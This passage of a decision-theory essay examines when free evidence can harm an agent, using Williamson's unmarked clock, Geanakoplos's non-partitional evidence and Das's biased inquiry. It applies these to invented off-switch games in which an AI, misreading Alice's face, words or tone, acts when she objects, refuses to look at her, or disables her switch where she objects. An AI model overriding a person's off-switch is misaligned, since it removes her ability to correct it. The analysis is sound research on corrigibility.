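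The viewer knows that the hand is between 52 and 54 but doesn't know that they know it. Williamson takes a person's evidence to be everything they know, so the probability on the viewer's evidence that they know it is only one in three. For a margin of h positions, the probability is 1/(2h + 1), which is below 5% when h is 10.

### A look that leads to the losing bet

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, used the clock to construct a counterexample to Good's theorem. Their clock has 60 equally likely positions, numbered 0 to 59, and a margin of one. The viewer can buy a bet called ODD, which costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, a similar bet called EVEN, or neither. They may look at the clock first for free.

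Without looking, the viewer gives each bet a probability of one half. Each is then worth 10 cents less than it costs, so they buy neither. If they look when the hand is at 53, they can only narrow its position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so updating on this gives EVEN a probability of 2/3 and makes it worth about 7 cents more than it costs. They buy it and lose 60 cents, because 53 is odd. They would buy the losing bet at every other position too, since both neighbours of an odd number are even and both neighbours of an even number are odd. The viewer can work this out beforehand, so they do better not to look.

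Someone who knows the set-up would still buy the losing bet. They know that they receive the evidence "51, 52 or 53" only when the hand is at 52, and that ODD then loses. But they can't use this knowledge, because they don't know that "51, 52 or 53" is the evidence they received.

Ahmed and Salow trace the failure to a formula in Good's proof. The formula calculates the value of learning before deciding, and it weights each piece of evidence by its probability. On the clock, each of the 60 possible pieces of evidence has a probability of 3/60, so the weights add up to 3 instead of 1.

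Changing the weights alone would not repair the formula. Given that the hand is at 51, 52 or 53, the probability of an odd number is 2/3. Given that the viewer has *received* this evidence, the hand must be at 52, so the probability is 0. If the possible observations formed a partition, these two probabilities would be equal. The clock therefore counts against Good's assumption that an observation always settles which cell of a partition is true. Ahmed and Salow give a separate counterexample about agents who avoid risk in ways that expected utility theory does not allow.

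### The clock as an off-switch game

Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* uses a four-position clock, which is small enough to turn into an off-switch game. The game below is an invented illustration. The four positions stand for four equally likely states of Alice's preferences about a plan, which is worth 1.2 to her in states 1 and 3 and −1 in states 2 and 4. The AI watches her face and can judge her state only to within one position, so it rules out only the state opposite the true one. It then conditionalizes and decides for itself, as in advisory deference.

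| Alice's state | Value of the plan to her | States the AI cannot rule out | Value of acting, as the AI sees it | What the AI does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 4, 1, 2 | −0.27 | Stops | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 2, 3 | +0.47 | Acts | −1 |
| 3 | +1.2 | 2, 3, 4 | −0.27 | Stops | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 3, 4, 1 | +0.47 | Acts | −1 |

The AI stops whenever Alice approves of the plan and acts whenever she objects. Looking at her face is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−1) = −0.5. Acting at once is worth 0.1, the average of 1.2 and −1. An AI that could foresee how it would respond to her face would prefer not to look. It would therefore have a reason to refuse to listen, which an AI under Good's assumptions would not have, although that AI might still ignore a "no".

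Binding deference does much better. If Alice knows what she wants and holds a working switch, the plan goes ahead only in states 1 and 3, which is worth ½ × 1.2 = 0.6. The AI's poor view of what she wants does no harm, because her decision takes effect whatever the AI believes.

The AI would still leave the switch alone if it had looked at her face first. In state 2, it wrongly puts the probability that she approves at 2/3. It then values acting at 0.47 and letting her decide at 2/3 × 1.2 = 0.8. In state 1, it values stopping at 0 and letting her decide at 0.4. The theorem for an infallible person holds whatever the AI believes, even when looking at her face has misled it.

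Looking first does matter if Alice can be wrong. By the earlier formula, L / (G + L), an AI that has not looked would defer to her at any error rate up to about 45%. After a look in state 2 or 4, the limit falls to about 29%. If Alice gave the wrong answer a third of the time, the AI would have reason to leave the switch alone before looking at her, but after looking it would have reason to disable the switch in exactly the states where she objects.

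The reversal does not depend on the exact payoffs. If the possible loss is 1, it happens for any possible gain between 0.5 and 2. Outside that range, the AI makes the same choice whatever it sees. This failure therefore differs from the one in the hotel case, where the assistant ignored Alice because it was already confident she would like the hotel. However, the reversal requires Alice's preference to alternate from each state to the next, like odd and even numbers, and few real preferences are likely to do that.

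### Can anyone fail to know their own evidence?

Ahmed and Salow consider three objections to their betting case. The most direct is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the description of the clock must be wrong. They agree that this is a natural thought, but reply that it conflicts with another natural thought, that a look at an unmarked clock reveals what they say it does.

They leave the matter open. They set out to show that "look before you leap, if looking is free" is not a platitude, and for that it is enough that the principle depends on a disputed view of perception. This is a good reply for their purpose, but it does not show that any AI would in fact do worse by looking. An AI would do worse only if its evidence really overlapped in this way.

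Another objection is that nobody can act on beliefs they cannot identify. If looking at the clock leaves someone unsure what their evidence is, they will also be unsure of their own probabilities, so they cannot work out which bet has the higher expected utility. Ahmed and Salow reply that a choice is rational if it fits the agent's beliefs and desires, whether or not the agent has inspected them.

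Their example is Chrysippus's dog, which comes to three paths while chasing its quarry, smells that the quarry took neither of the first two, and sets off down the third. The choice is rational given the dog's belief, even though the dog does not know it has that belief. The reply is at least as plausible for a machine, which can act on a stored probability without separately recording what that probability is.

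A milder version of this objection requires only that agents know what they prefer. Ahmed and Salow adapt the clock example to meet it. Suppose the viewer gets a slightly longer look when the hand is at an odd number, which is enough to identify its exact position, but can't tell whether the look was longer. If the number is odd, they become certain that it is. If it's even, they think there is a 2/3 chance that it's odd. Either way they prefer ODD and know that they do. They win 40 cents half the time and lose 60 cents otherwise, so looking costs them 10 cents on average.

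The off-switch game has a similar variant. If the AI sees states 2 and 4 exactly but states 1 and 3 only roughly, it will stop in every state. Always stopping is worth 0, compared with 0.1 for acting at once.

In Ahmed and Salow's variant, a look can raise the viewer's confidence that the number is odd but can never lower it. *Externalism* about evidence is the view that people can have evidence without being able to tell that they have it. According to *Updating for Externalists*, Salow argued in 2018 that if cases like the clock are possible, externalism and conditionalization together permit such biased inquiry. He recommended rejecting externalism, the view of evidence on which his and Ahmed's betting case depends.

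### Beliefs that peak at the centre

The remaining objection is to the probabilities, not to the overall structure of the case. After a look, the viewer might think the middle of the range is more likely than its edges. If the hand is at 52 and they give 52 a probability of 0.8 and 51 and 53 a probability of 0.1 each, they will buy EVEN and win.

Ahmed and Salow work out how flat the probabilities have to be for the problem to arise. Suppose the viewer gives probability y to each neighbouring position and 1 − 2y to the true one. The viewer then gives the losing bet a probability of 2y. Suppose also that each bet pays a dollar and costs c dollars. The problem arises when c is above 0.5, so that the viewer buys nothing without looking, and below 2y, so that they buy the losing bet after looking. Such a price exists exactly when y is above 0.25.

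Ahmed and Salow think nothing rules out values of y above 0.25. They imagine a viewer who repeatedly guesses the hand's position after a quick look, is right a third of the time and is never off by more than one position. They also sketch a visual system that could produce fairly flat probabilities. Its receptors fire fastest at the hand's true position and more slowly further away, following a bell curve, and the viewer rules out any position whose receptors fire below some threshold. The probabilities would then fall gently near the centre and sharply further out.

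The payoffs in the off-switch game are already fixed, so the threshold is slightly different. Let y be the probability the AI gives to each state next to Alice's true one.

| Probability of each neighbouring state (y) | When Alice approves | When Alice objects | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.273 | Stops | Acts | −0.5 |
| Between 0.227 and 0.273 | Acts | Acts | 0.1 |
| Below 0.227 | Acts | Stops | 0.6 |

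Looking does harm only if the AI gives Alice's true state a probability below about 45%. If that probability is above about 55%, looking is as good as a binding switch held by Alice. The four-state failure therefore occurs only when the AI's impressions lead it to consider neighbouring states almost equally likely.

### Overlapping evidence or a noisy sensor?

Ahmed and Salow's guesser, who is right one time in three, could equally well be using an ordinary but inaccurate measuring instrument. In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) argues that this is the standard way to understand a look at the clock. Suppose the hand is at 23 and the margin is two positions. The viewer might get a reading of 21, and would then know that the hand is somewhere from 19 to 23. This range is centred on the reading rather than on the hand's actual position.

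In Williamson's simple clock model, the range is always centred on the hand's true position. McCutcheon concludes that the model fits only viewers who are in one sense perfect observers but do not realise it.

This difference can reverse the value of looking. Suppose the AI gets a reading of Alice's state that is equally likely to be correct, one state too high, or one state too low. A reading of 2 leaves states 1, 2 and 3 equally likely, so the AI acts, as it did before. But now Alice approves in two out of three cases where the reading is 2. Acting on a reading of 2 or 4 is worth 0.47 on average. The AI gets such readings half the time and stops otherwise, so looking is worth about 0.23, compared with 0.1 for acting at once. The AI has the same possible beliefs in both versions and acts on them in the same way, but those beliefs relate differently to Alice's true state.

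Ye describes an intermediate case. The viewer of the four-position clock correctly identifies their evidence 80% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for the evidence they would have got at a neighbouring position. On average, betting according to their beliefs loses them 40 cents, while doing the opposite would gain them 20 cents.

A similar calculation works for the off-switch game. If q is the probability that the AI's impression is centred on Alice's true state, and it is otherwise centred on a neighbouring state, looking is worth

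0.6 − 1.1q.

This is −0.28 when q is 0.8, and it is better than acting at once only if q is below about 0.45. The AI does worse as its impressions become more accurate because its beliefs always give the centre of the impression a probability of only one third. If it knew that q was 0.8 and could conditionalize on the impression itself, it would give the centre a probability of 0.8, and looking would be worth 0.38.

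McCutcheon classes this kind of mismatch as systematic error, and argues that ideally rational agents are subject only to random error. By this standard, the ideal probability for a claim is the proportion of cases with exactly the same evidence in which the claim is true. If the viewer has certain evidence only when the hand is at 21, the ideal probability for 21 given that evidence is 1. A viewer who gives it one third has made a mistake, so the case is not a counterexample to claims about ideal agents.

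Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, also reject a margin centred on the true state. Suppose it feels like 70 degrees to someone who cannot detect differences smaller than 5 degrees. On their account, that person knows the temperature is between 65 and 75, as long as it really is. In Williamson's model, the range widens as the real temperature moves away from the apparent one, so if it is 69 degrees, the person does not know that it is at least 65.

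Cohen and Comesaña find this hard to believe. If someone tells a friend that the temperature is at least 65 degrees, and the friend's thermometer then shows 69, it would be strange to say that the first person had not known it was at least 65. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that applying this account to the clock would make the case consistent with Good's theorem, but they note that Williamson and others have criticised the account.

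Centring the margin on appearances may just move the problem from positions to appearances. Williamson had answered earlier critics by saying that positions a viewer cannot tell apart may still look different, in ways the viewer cannot tell apart either.

Williamson develops the point in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* by imagining a perfectly accurate image of the clock face inside someone's brain. The brain would then carry exact information about the hand, but the person would still have to read the image. Being internal does not make a state easy to read. A person's body carries exact information about their blood pressure, for example, but they have to measure it.

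The same paper proves that the overlap also occurs in much richer models than the original clock, including ones where viewers do not know how good their own eyesight is. Williamson assumes that the set-up favours no position over any other, that the viewer can rule out some positions, and that there is some slight turn of the hand that the viewer cannot detect, together with the matching change in how the hand appears. If the evidence formed a partition, a viewer who could not rule out one such turn could not rule out two in a row, or three. After enough turns, the hand would reach a position that the viewer can rule out, which is a contradiction.

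The noisy-sensor account avoids this conclusion because it assumes that the viewer can detect any change in the reading. Two readings count as different evidence however slightly they differ.

### Faces, tone of voice and choices

Williamson thinks that neither vision nor introspection is that precise. But a computer can distinguish stored readings of 21 and 22 without error. When Alice clicks a button, types a reply or picks one hotel over another, the AI receives a definite record and can conditionalize on it. As with the noisy line, the evidence is partitional and Good's theorem applies, even if her choice is a poor guide to what she wants.

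Faces and voices are a harder case. Cameras and microphones also produce exact numbers, so the raw input is partitional, but the part of the system that makes decisions may receive only a summary, such as an estimate of how pleased Alice looks. If that part conditionalizes on the exact value of the estimate, using a correct model of how such values arise, it has a noisy sensor.

The clock problem arises if the decision-making part uses the estimate only to rule out distant states. It would then believe that Alice is in state 1, 2 or 3, but ignore that it forms this belief only when she is in state 2. A system that reads faces or voices doesn't have to work this way, so the noisy-sensor account seems the better default for machines.

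Even rough perception may not produce a margin for error in every case. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's argument for such margins fails when the quantity is the same in all close cases. Someone who has been a vegetarian for forty years could hardly have wanted the steak, so Williamson's argument gives no reason to think that an AI with a rough view of her could not know this preference exactly. Her mood that evening is more like the position of the clock's hand, because it could easily have been slightly different.

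If a system did behave like the AI in the four-state game, Williamson and McCutcheon would explain what went wrong differently. On Williamson's account, it conditionalized correctly on overlapping evidence, and Good's theorem did not apply. On McCutcheon's, it had exact evidence and misused it. Ahmed and Salow note that John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that free information can harm agents who process partitional evidence badly, for instance by taking signals at face value. They maintain that the clock is different because it would mislead even an agent without such faults.

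Looking is worth −0.5 to the AI on either account, but the accounts suggest different remedies. If the AI is misusing exact evidence, its designers can test it on cases where they already know what Alice wants. They would find that she objects whenever the AI is fairly confident that she approves, and they could correct its model of her. If the overlap is genuine, that correction would not help, because to apply it the AI would have to recognise which impression it had received.

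## An AI that notices clear signs but not their absence

In the clock example, evidence overlapped because the viewer could not tell neighbouring positions apart. Evidence can also overlap because of a more ordinary failing. An AI might recognise every sign Alice gives but fail to notice when she gives none. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) works out exactly when failings of this kind can make free information harmful.

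Sherlock Holmes found it significant that a dog did nothing in the night. Dr Watson would have noticed barking, but he did not notice its absence. Geanakoplos suggests that most people are more like Watson. They take signals at face value, overlook things that fail to happen, ignore unpleasant news, and forget.

### A missing smile

A *possibility correspondence* lists, for each state of the world, the states an agent considers possible when that state is actual. In one of Geanakoplos's examples, a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. Scientists would notice the rays, look for the cause and discover the decay, so in that state they consider only decay possible. If the layer is intact, there are no gamma rays, but nobody has thought to look for them, so the scientists consider both states possible.

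An ideal reasoner would conclude from the lack of gamma rays that the ozone layer is intact. The scientists cannot, because they violate *negative introspection*, the principle that people can tell when their evidence does not establish a claim. When the ozone layer is intact, the scientists' evidence does not establish that it is decaying. But they cannot tell this, because they have not ruled out that the layer is decaying, in which case their evidence would establish the decay.

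An AI could be in the same position with Alice. Suppose she smiles when, and only when, she approves of a plan. The AI notices every smile but does not register a missing one. She is as likely to approve as to object, and the plan is worth 1 to her if she approves and −2 if she objects. These payoffs come from a bet in another of Geanakoplos's examples.

| Alice's view | What the AI considers possible | Value of acting, as the AI sees it | What the AI does | Payoff |
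|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves (smiles) | Approval | 1 | Acts | 1 |
| Objects (no smile) | Approval or objection | −0.5 | Stops | 0 |

Without looking at her, the AI would stop and get 0. Looking is worth 0.5, so the AI gains from it even though it misses half of what it could learn from her face.

If an objection meant a loss of only 0.5, the AI would act without looking, for an average of 0.25. It would also act after looking, since a missing smile would leave its beliefs unchanged, so looking would average 0.25 as well. An AI that registered missing smiles would do better, averaging 0.5. Looking still does no harm, because the AI learns the truth when Alice smiles and otherwise does what it would have done anyway.

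### A frown and a pause

A second sign can make looking harmful. Geanakoplos describes an agent facing three states, a, b and c, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. In state a, the agent considers a and b possible, in state c it considers b and c possible, and in state b it knows the state. A bet wins 1 in state b and loses 1 in the other two. With no information, the agent would decline the bet, which is worth −1/7 on average, but with its information it always accepts.

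Reversing the payoffs gives an off-switch game, as in this invented example. When Alice objects to a plan, she frowns and pauses before speaking. When she approves, she may frown because she is concentrating or pause because she is busy, but she never does both. The AI notices every frown and pause, but not when either is missing.

| State | Probability | Alice's signs | Value of the plan to her | States the AI considers possible | Value of acting, as the AI sees it |
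|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/7 | Frown | +1 | a, b | −0.2 |
| b | 3/7 | Frown and pause | −1 | b | −1 |
| c | 2/7 | Pause | +1 | b, c | −0.2 |

After looking at Alice, the AI stops in every state, so looking is worth 0. Acting without looking is worth 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. An AI that could foresee its own reactions would therefore prefer to act without looking, even though its only error after looking is to be too cautious.

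The AI goes wrong because every reading includes state b. After seeing only a frown, it puts the probability that Alice objects at 3/5, but she never objects when she only frowns. The AI could work this out by reasoning that it would have noticed a pause if there had been one, which would turn its evidence into a partition.

A working switch avoids the problem. If Alice knows what she wants, letting her decide is worth 4/7. An AI that had seen only a frown would value letting her decide at 0.4 and stopping at 0, so it would still leave the switch alone. Looking first can even help if Alice is fallible. If her answer is wrong 10% of the time, asking without looking is worth about 0.47, while looking first is worth about 0.51, because the AI then asks her in states a and c and switches itself off in state b.

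### Three conditions for harmless information

Geanakoplos found three properties that together separate harmless cases such as the smile from harmful ones such as the frown and pause.

- The agent never rules out the true state.
- The agent knows what it knows. If it can rule out a state now, it could also rule it out in every state it considers possible.
- The agent's readings are *nested*: any two of them either have no state in common, or one contains the other.

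The smile case has all three properties. Its two readings are "approval" and "approval or objection", and the second contains the first. The clock case lacks the property of knowing what one knows. The frown case lacks only nestedness, because its readings "a or b" and "b or c" share state b but neither contains the other.

Nestedness can be understood in terms of memory. Suppose an agent receives two reports, each good or bad, and remembers only the good ones. Its readings are not nested, because after a good report followed by a bad one it remembers only the first, and after a bad report followed by a good one it remembers only the second. Geanakoplos proves that if an agent's readings are nested and never exclude the truth, the agent can be described as remembering facts in a fixed order. It may remember more of the list on some occasions than on others, but it never remembers a later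 item without the earlier ones. An assistant that remembers Alice's praise but disregards her complaints does not fit this description.

The theorem is that if an agent has all three properties, free information never lowers its expected payoff in any decision problem, compared with having no information or any less detailed information that forms a partition. If any of the properties is missing, there is some decision problem in which the agent would do better with less information. The theorem extends Good's because an agent with partitional evidence always has the three properties, but an agent can also have them without partitional evidence.

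The proof is by induction on the number of states. If there is only one state, the agent has nothing to learn. If there are more, the proof first sets aside any states in which the agent learns nothing and so acts as it would have without looking.

Let K be the largest of the remaining readings. In any state inside K, the agent considers only states in K possible, because it knows what it knows. In any remaining state outside K, the agent's reading includes that state, because it never rules out the truth. If this reading overlapped K, nestedness would require it to contain all of K as well, making it larger than K. This is impossible because K is the largest, so the two do not overlap. The reading also cannot include a state in which the agent would learn nothing, since the agent would then fail to know what it knows.

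The remaining states therefore split into those inside K and those outside it, and no reading in one group includes a state from the other. Each group has fewer states than the whole, so the theorem holds within it by induction. The agent does at least as well in each group as it would by choosing without looking, and summing over all the groups gives the result. This division is impossible in the frown case, because if K is "a or b", the reading in state c still includes b.

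For the converse, an agent that rules out the truth is easy to harm because it will bet any amount against the actual state. The three-state bet shows how a lack of nestedness can harm an agent. A further example covers agents that do not know what they know, and it bears on preferences that vary by degree.

### Does it help to know one's own choice?

One objection to the clock case was that agents should at least know what they prefer. Geanakoplos proves that agents who always know which act they are choosing must still never rule out the truth, but they can do without the other two properties if their readings pass a balancing test.

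The test is whether we can give each reading a weight of zero or more so that, for every state, the weights of the readings that include it add up to 1. This must also be possible within any smaller set of states if the agent always recognises when the true state is in that set. A partition passes because we can give each cell a weight of 1.

The frown case fails. State a appears only in the reading "a or b", and state c only in "b or c", so each of these readings must have a weight of 1. State b appears in both, so its total is already 2, and the reading "b" would need a weight of −1. The case fails even though the AI stops after every reading and so always knows what it will do.

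### Evidence that can only reassure

The same pattern of evidence that made the AI in the frown case too cautious can also make an AI too bold. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, calls an inquiry biased if it will raise the inquirer's confidence in some claim whatever they find. This cannot happen with partitional evidence, because someone's present probability for a claim is then the average of the probabilities they might have after learning, and an average cannot be lower than all the values it averages.

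In Das's example, someone is about to look at a wall and smell it. They are 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. They give a probability of 0.5% to its being white sandalwood under red light, and 0.5% to its being red ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. In all three cases, it will look red and smell of sandalwood. They know it is not both white and made of ordinary wood.

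Das assumes that seeing and smelling can reveal facts about the wall itself, but that false claims are never evidence. If the wall is red sandalwood, the person learns both its colour and its material, and their probability that it is red sandalwood rises to 1. If it is white sandalwood, they learn from the smell that it is sandalwood, but looking at it gives them no evidence about its colour. They can rule out ordinary wood, but because the wall looks red, they cannot tell that they have not seen a red wall. Their probability for red sandalwood therefore rises to about 0.995. It rises to the same value if the wall is red but made of ordinary wood, so it goes up in every case.

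This leads to a loss when the person chooses between two bets. The first pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and nothing otherwise, and the second pays 0.9925 regardless. Before looking, the person prefers the second bet, because the first is worth only 0.99. After looking, they always prefer the first. By their original probabilities, looking costs them 0.0025.

The readings have the same structure as in the frown case, with red sandalwood in place of state b. Das stresses that the wall example differs from the clock because the person always knows what they know. Someone can dismiss the clock by rejecting Williamson's margins for error, but that would not remove the problem with the wall, where only negative introspection fails.

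### Approval in words and tone

The wall example can be restated in terms of Alice's approval. Suppose she wants a plan to go ahead only if she finds it useful and feels comfortable with it. The AI can normally tell from her words whether she finds it useful, and from her tone whether she is comfortable. But she may praise a useless plan out of politeness, or sound cheerful to hide her discomfort. The AI gives each of these a probability of 0.005 and is certain that they never happen together. Acting gains 1 if her approval is real and loses 150 if it is not.

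If the AI doesn't listen to her, it values acting at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51, so it stays off. If its evidence is like the evidence about the wall, listening to her has the following effects.

| Alice's approval | Probability | AI's confidence that it is real, after listening | Value of acting, as the AI sees it | What the AI does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | Acts | 1 |
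| Words mislead | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.24 | Acts | −150 |
| Tone misleads | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.24 | Acts | −150 |

The AI now acts in every case, for an expected loss of 0.51, and would have done better not to listen. This happens whenever the possible loss is between 99 and 198. If the possible loss is smaller, the AI would act even without listening, and if it is larger, the AI would stay off whenever her words or tone misled it.

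Here, too, the harm depends on the AI deciding for itself. If Alice holds the switch and knows what she wants, an AI that her words have misled expects 0.995 from letting her decide and 0.24 from acting. It would leave the switch alone unless it thought her answers were wrong more than about 43% of the time. When she really does approve, the AI is certain of it and has no reason to wait for an answer that could be wrong, but acting is then what she wants.

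If her answers are wrong 10% of the time, listening first and then choosing between acting, stopping and letting her decide gives the AI an expected value of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for letting her decide without listening first.

### How general is the problem?

Das proves that agents who never rule out the truth and who know what they know can face biased inquiries exactly when their evidence lacks a property called *divergence*. Evidence is divergent if, whenever the readings in two states overlap, there is some state in which the agent would consider both possible. In the wall case, the readings for white sandalwood and red ordinary wood overlap, but the person never considers both states possible after looking.

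Any biased inquiry can be exploited with the two bets described above. The sure payment only has to lie between the agent's present probability and the lowest probability it could have after the inquiry. In the wall case, the sure payment of 0.9925 is halfway between 0.99 and 0.995.

The result also strengthens part of Geanakoplos's. To show that a lack of nestedness can do harm, Geanakoplos picks three states and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Das objects that a rational agent should not give zero probability to a state its evidence leaves open. Das shows that when evidence lacks divergence, a harmful case exists even if every state has nonzero probability.

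The wall and approval cases assume that both sources are never wrong at once, which seems artificial. Without this assumption, the evidence becomes divergent, so the inquiry is no longer biased, but it can still be harmful. Das's *Externalism and the Value of Information* gives an example in which sight and smell mislead independently, each with probability 0.01. A gamble wins 100 if the wall is red sandalwood and loses 5,000 otherwise. Before examining the wall, the person should decline, because the gamble's expected value is 0.9801 × 100 − 0.0199 × 5,000 = −1.49. After examining it, they accept unless both senses have misled them, for an expected loss of 0.99, whereas declining would have lost nothing.

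This four-state example has the same structure as the example of the agent who remembers only good reports. An assistant that asked Alice two questions and remembered only the favourable answers would reason the same way, even if it heard both answers correctly.

In the four-state case, when both senses mislead, the person declines the gamble but thinks they might be in a state where they would accept it. Das shows that if people in this case always knew what they were going to choose, looking could not make them worse off than not looking. Knowing their choice would not help in the three-state version, because the person makes the same choice every time.

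### Is the AI making a mistake?

Geanakoplos treats all such cases as errors, because an agent who understood how its readings arise would draw conclusions from what it had not noticed. Geanakoplos also shows that an agent with faulty readings behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with exact evidence but the wrong prior. The AI in the frown case behaves as if Alice often frowned without pausing when she objected, though she never does.

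Das disagrees, at least about perception. Our senses can mislead us without giving any clue that they have. Someone looking at a white wall under red light has not learned that it is red, since it isn't, but they have no way of noticing that they haven't. It seems unfair to call them irrational for missing this gap in their evidence.

One could avoid this by saying the person's evidence covers only how things look and smell. That evidence would be the same in all three cases, so their confidence would stay at 0.99. Das replies that an infant seeing a hand for the first time would then need some reason, before having any experience, to think appearances are reliable. People can also misjudge how things appear to them. Someone who expects scalding water from a tap may for a few seconds mistake an ice-cold sensation for a hot one.

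Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* uses a similar wall to argue against externalism about evidence. In his example, someone wants to believe that they are popular and has a friend who knows whether they are. If they are popular, the friend shows them a red wall and lets them hear a real bird. If not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to fake, using a white wall under red light or a bird flute. On Das's view of evidence, someone who started out 50% confident that they were popular would end up either 67% confident or certain, and they could arrange this knowing in advance that their confidence would rise.

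Salow finds this absurd, and he seems right, since nobody could learn that they are popular from a procedure they know will reassure them either way. He concludes that evidence always reveals what it does not include, though he admits it is a deep puzzle how to accept this without becoming a sceptic about the external world. Das accepts the bias and gives up the principle that free evidence is always worth having. Ye notes that others consider conflict with that principle a serious objection to a theory.

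Dorst, in *Evidence*, takes the middle position that rational people can be unsure what their evidence supports but should always expect to do at least as well by using it as by ignoring it. That rules out the wall case as first described. According to Das, Dorst describes the case differently, dividing the red sandalwood state in two. A person who sees only that the wall is red rules out one half, and a person who smells only that it is sandalwood rules out the other. The two readings then no longer overlap, and the evidence is nested. Das finds this arbitrary, because seeing that a wall is red gives nobody a reason to rule out some ways of its being red sandalwood and not others.

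Some cases where people seem unable to tell what evidence is missing have a simpler explanation. Salow discusses someone waiting in a coffee shop for an old school friend. Several vaguely familiar strangers come in, and each time the person is unsure whether it is her. When the friend arrives, the person recognises her at once. They were unsure about the strangers because they did not know beforehand that they would certainly recognise her. If they had known, they could have ruled out each stranger immediately.

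The same explanation could apply to an AI that sees no smile. It may reasonably be unsure whether Alice always smiles when she approves. If so, a missing smile is only weak evidence that she objects. The AI departs from Good's assumptions only if it knows that she always smiles when she approves and still concludes nothing from a missing smile.

### What a recording can show

The dispute over perception is easier to settle for software, because its choices depend on the input it receives. Suppose Alice's polite praise and forced cheerfulness produce the same recording as real approval. The AI will then respond the same way in all three cases. If it conditionalizes on the recording, it learns nothing, remains 99% confident and stays off. It therefore cannot behave as in the table for words and tone, where it becomes certain when her approval is real and only 99.5% confident when it is not.

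The AI could, however, take the recording at face value and become certain in every case that she approves. It would then always act, with the same expected loss of 0.51. Das considers a similar version of the wall example, in which false claims can be evidence. Such an AI lacks the most basic of Geanakoplos's properties, since it sometimes rules out the truth. This fault seems more likely in practice than the one in the table, because it requires only a classifier that outputs "she approves" and a decision-making system that treats the output as a fact.

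If the recordings do differ, an AI could show the pattern in the table. One part of the system might confirm that her words are sincere only when they are, and likewise for her tone. Another part might update on the confirmations it receives and ignore the missing ones. But the system could then have recorded that a confirmation was missing, and an AI that knew how its detectors worked and still ignored this would be making the kind of error Geanakoplos described. Someone could easily build such a system by having it pass on a list of detected signs, with no entry for signs it looked for and did not find.

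## Preferences that vary by degree

The counterexamples so far depend on unusual preferences or unusual signs. In the four-position case, Alice's view of the plan flips at every step. Most preferences change more gradually. Someone who finds a room too warm at 25 degrees will also find it too warm at 26, so an AI that misjudges the temperature by a degree will usually still know whether to turn on the air conditioning.

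Leon, in *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?*, reports that the philosopher Sophie Horowitz regards cases like the clock as rare exceptions to the rule that evidence points towards the truth.

Even on the clock, a look is misleading only about some questions, such as whether the number is odd. In Dorst's version, with twelve positions and a margin of one, the same look is a good guide to whether the hand is between 1 and 6 or between 7 and 12. When the hand is at 6, for example, the viewer cannot rule out 5, 6 or 7, and two of these are in the correct half. The correct half gets a probability of at least 2/3 at every position.

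### When acting turns from bad to good only once

The following result and its proof are newly derived, not taken from the literature. Suppose the possible states lie in order on a line, and the AI can rule out every state more than a fixed number of steps from the true one. Call the states it cannot rule out its window. Suppose also that acting is bad in every state up to some point and good in every state above it. Then, whatever probabilities the AI starts with, looking and then deciding is at least as good on average as acting at once or stopping at once.

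For example, an AI may turn on the air conditioning for Alice. The room has five equally likely states, and the AI's estimate of the true state is off by at most one step.

| State of the room | Value of acting | States in the window | Value of acting, as the AI sees it | What the AI does | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cold) | −7 | 1, 2 | −4.5 | Stops | 0 |
| 2 (cool) | −2 | 1, 2, 3 | −3.33 | Stops | 0 |
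| 3 (mild) | −1 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.33 | Acts | −1 |
| 4 (warm) | +4 | 3, 4, 5 | 2.67 | Acts | 4 |
| 5 (hot) | +5 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | Acts | 5 |

Looking is worth 1.6 on average, compared with 0 for stopping at once and −0.2 for acting at once. The AI gets the mild state wrong, but even an AI that saw the room perfectly would average only 1.8.

The proof assumes that every state has some probability and multiplies the value of acting in each state by that probability. The AI acts if the sum of these weighted values over its window is positive, and stops otherwise.

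The AI must follow a cut-off, stopping in every state up to some state m and acting in every state above m. To see why, suppose it acts in some state. Its window there must include at least one good state. In the next state up, the window may gain a state at the top and lose one at the bottom. Any state it gains is good, because it lies above a good state. If the state it loses is bad, the total goes up. If the state it loses is good, every state left in the window is good. Either way, the total stays positive, so the AI acts in the next state too.

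Now compare looking with acting at once. The two differ only in the states up to m, so looking is at least as good if the weighted values of those states add up to zero or less. There are two cases:

- If the state just above m is bad, then every state up to m is bad and the sum is negative.
- Otherwise, every state above m is good. The AI stops at m, so the total for its window there is zero or less. Removing the good states above m cannot raise that total. The window must also contain a bad state, so every state below the window is bad, and adding those states cannot raise the total either.

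The comparison with stopping at once uses the same argument in the opposite direction. The weighted values of the lowest state where the AI acts and all the states above it add up to zero or more.

### More than two options

The proof extends to any number of options if they can be ordered so that, as the state rises, the higher of any two options goes from worse to better only once. Economists call this property *single-crossing differences*. *Playing it Safe* (2023) lists hiring, investing and saving among the decisions that often have it. Setting a thermostat has it too, if Alice's discomfort depends only on how far the room is from her ideal temperature. A setting of 22 degrees is then better for her than 20 exactly when her ideal is above 21.

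With several options, the AI's choice never moves down the order as the state rises. The gap between that choice and any fixed option is therefore a series of steps from one option to the next, and the two-option argument applies to each step.

If Alice's answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, asking her ranks between stopping and acting. When the plan is good for her, acting is best and stopping is worst, and when the plan is bad, the order reverses. An AI that can look before choosing to stop, ask or act therefore does at least as well as one that picks any of the three without looking.

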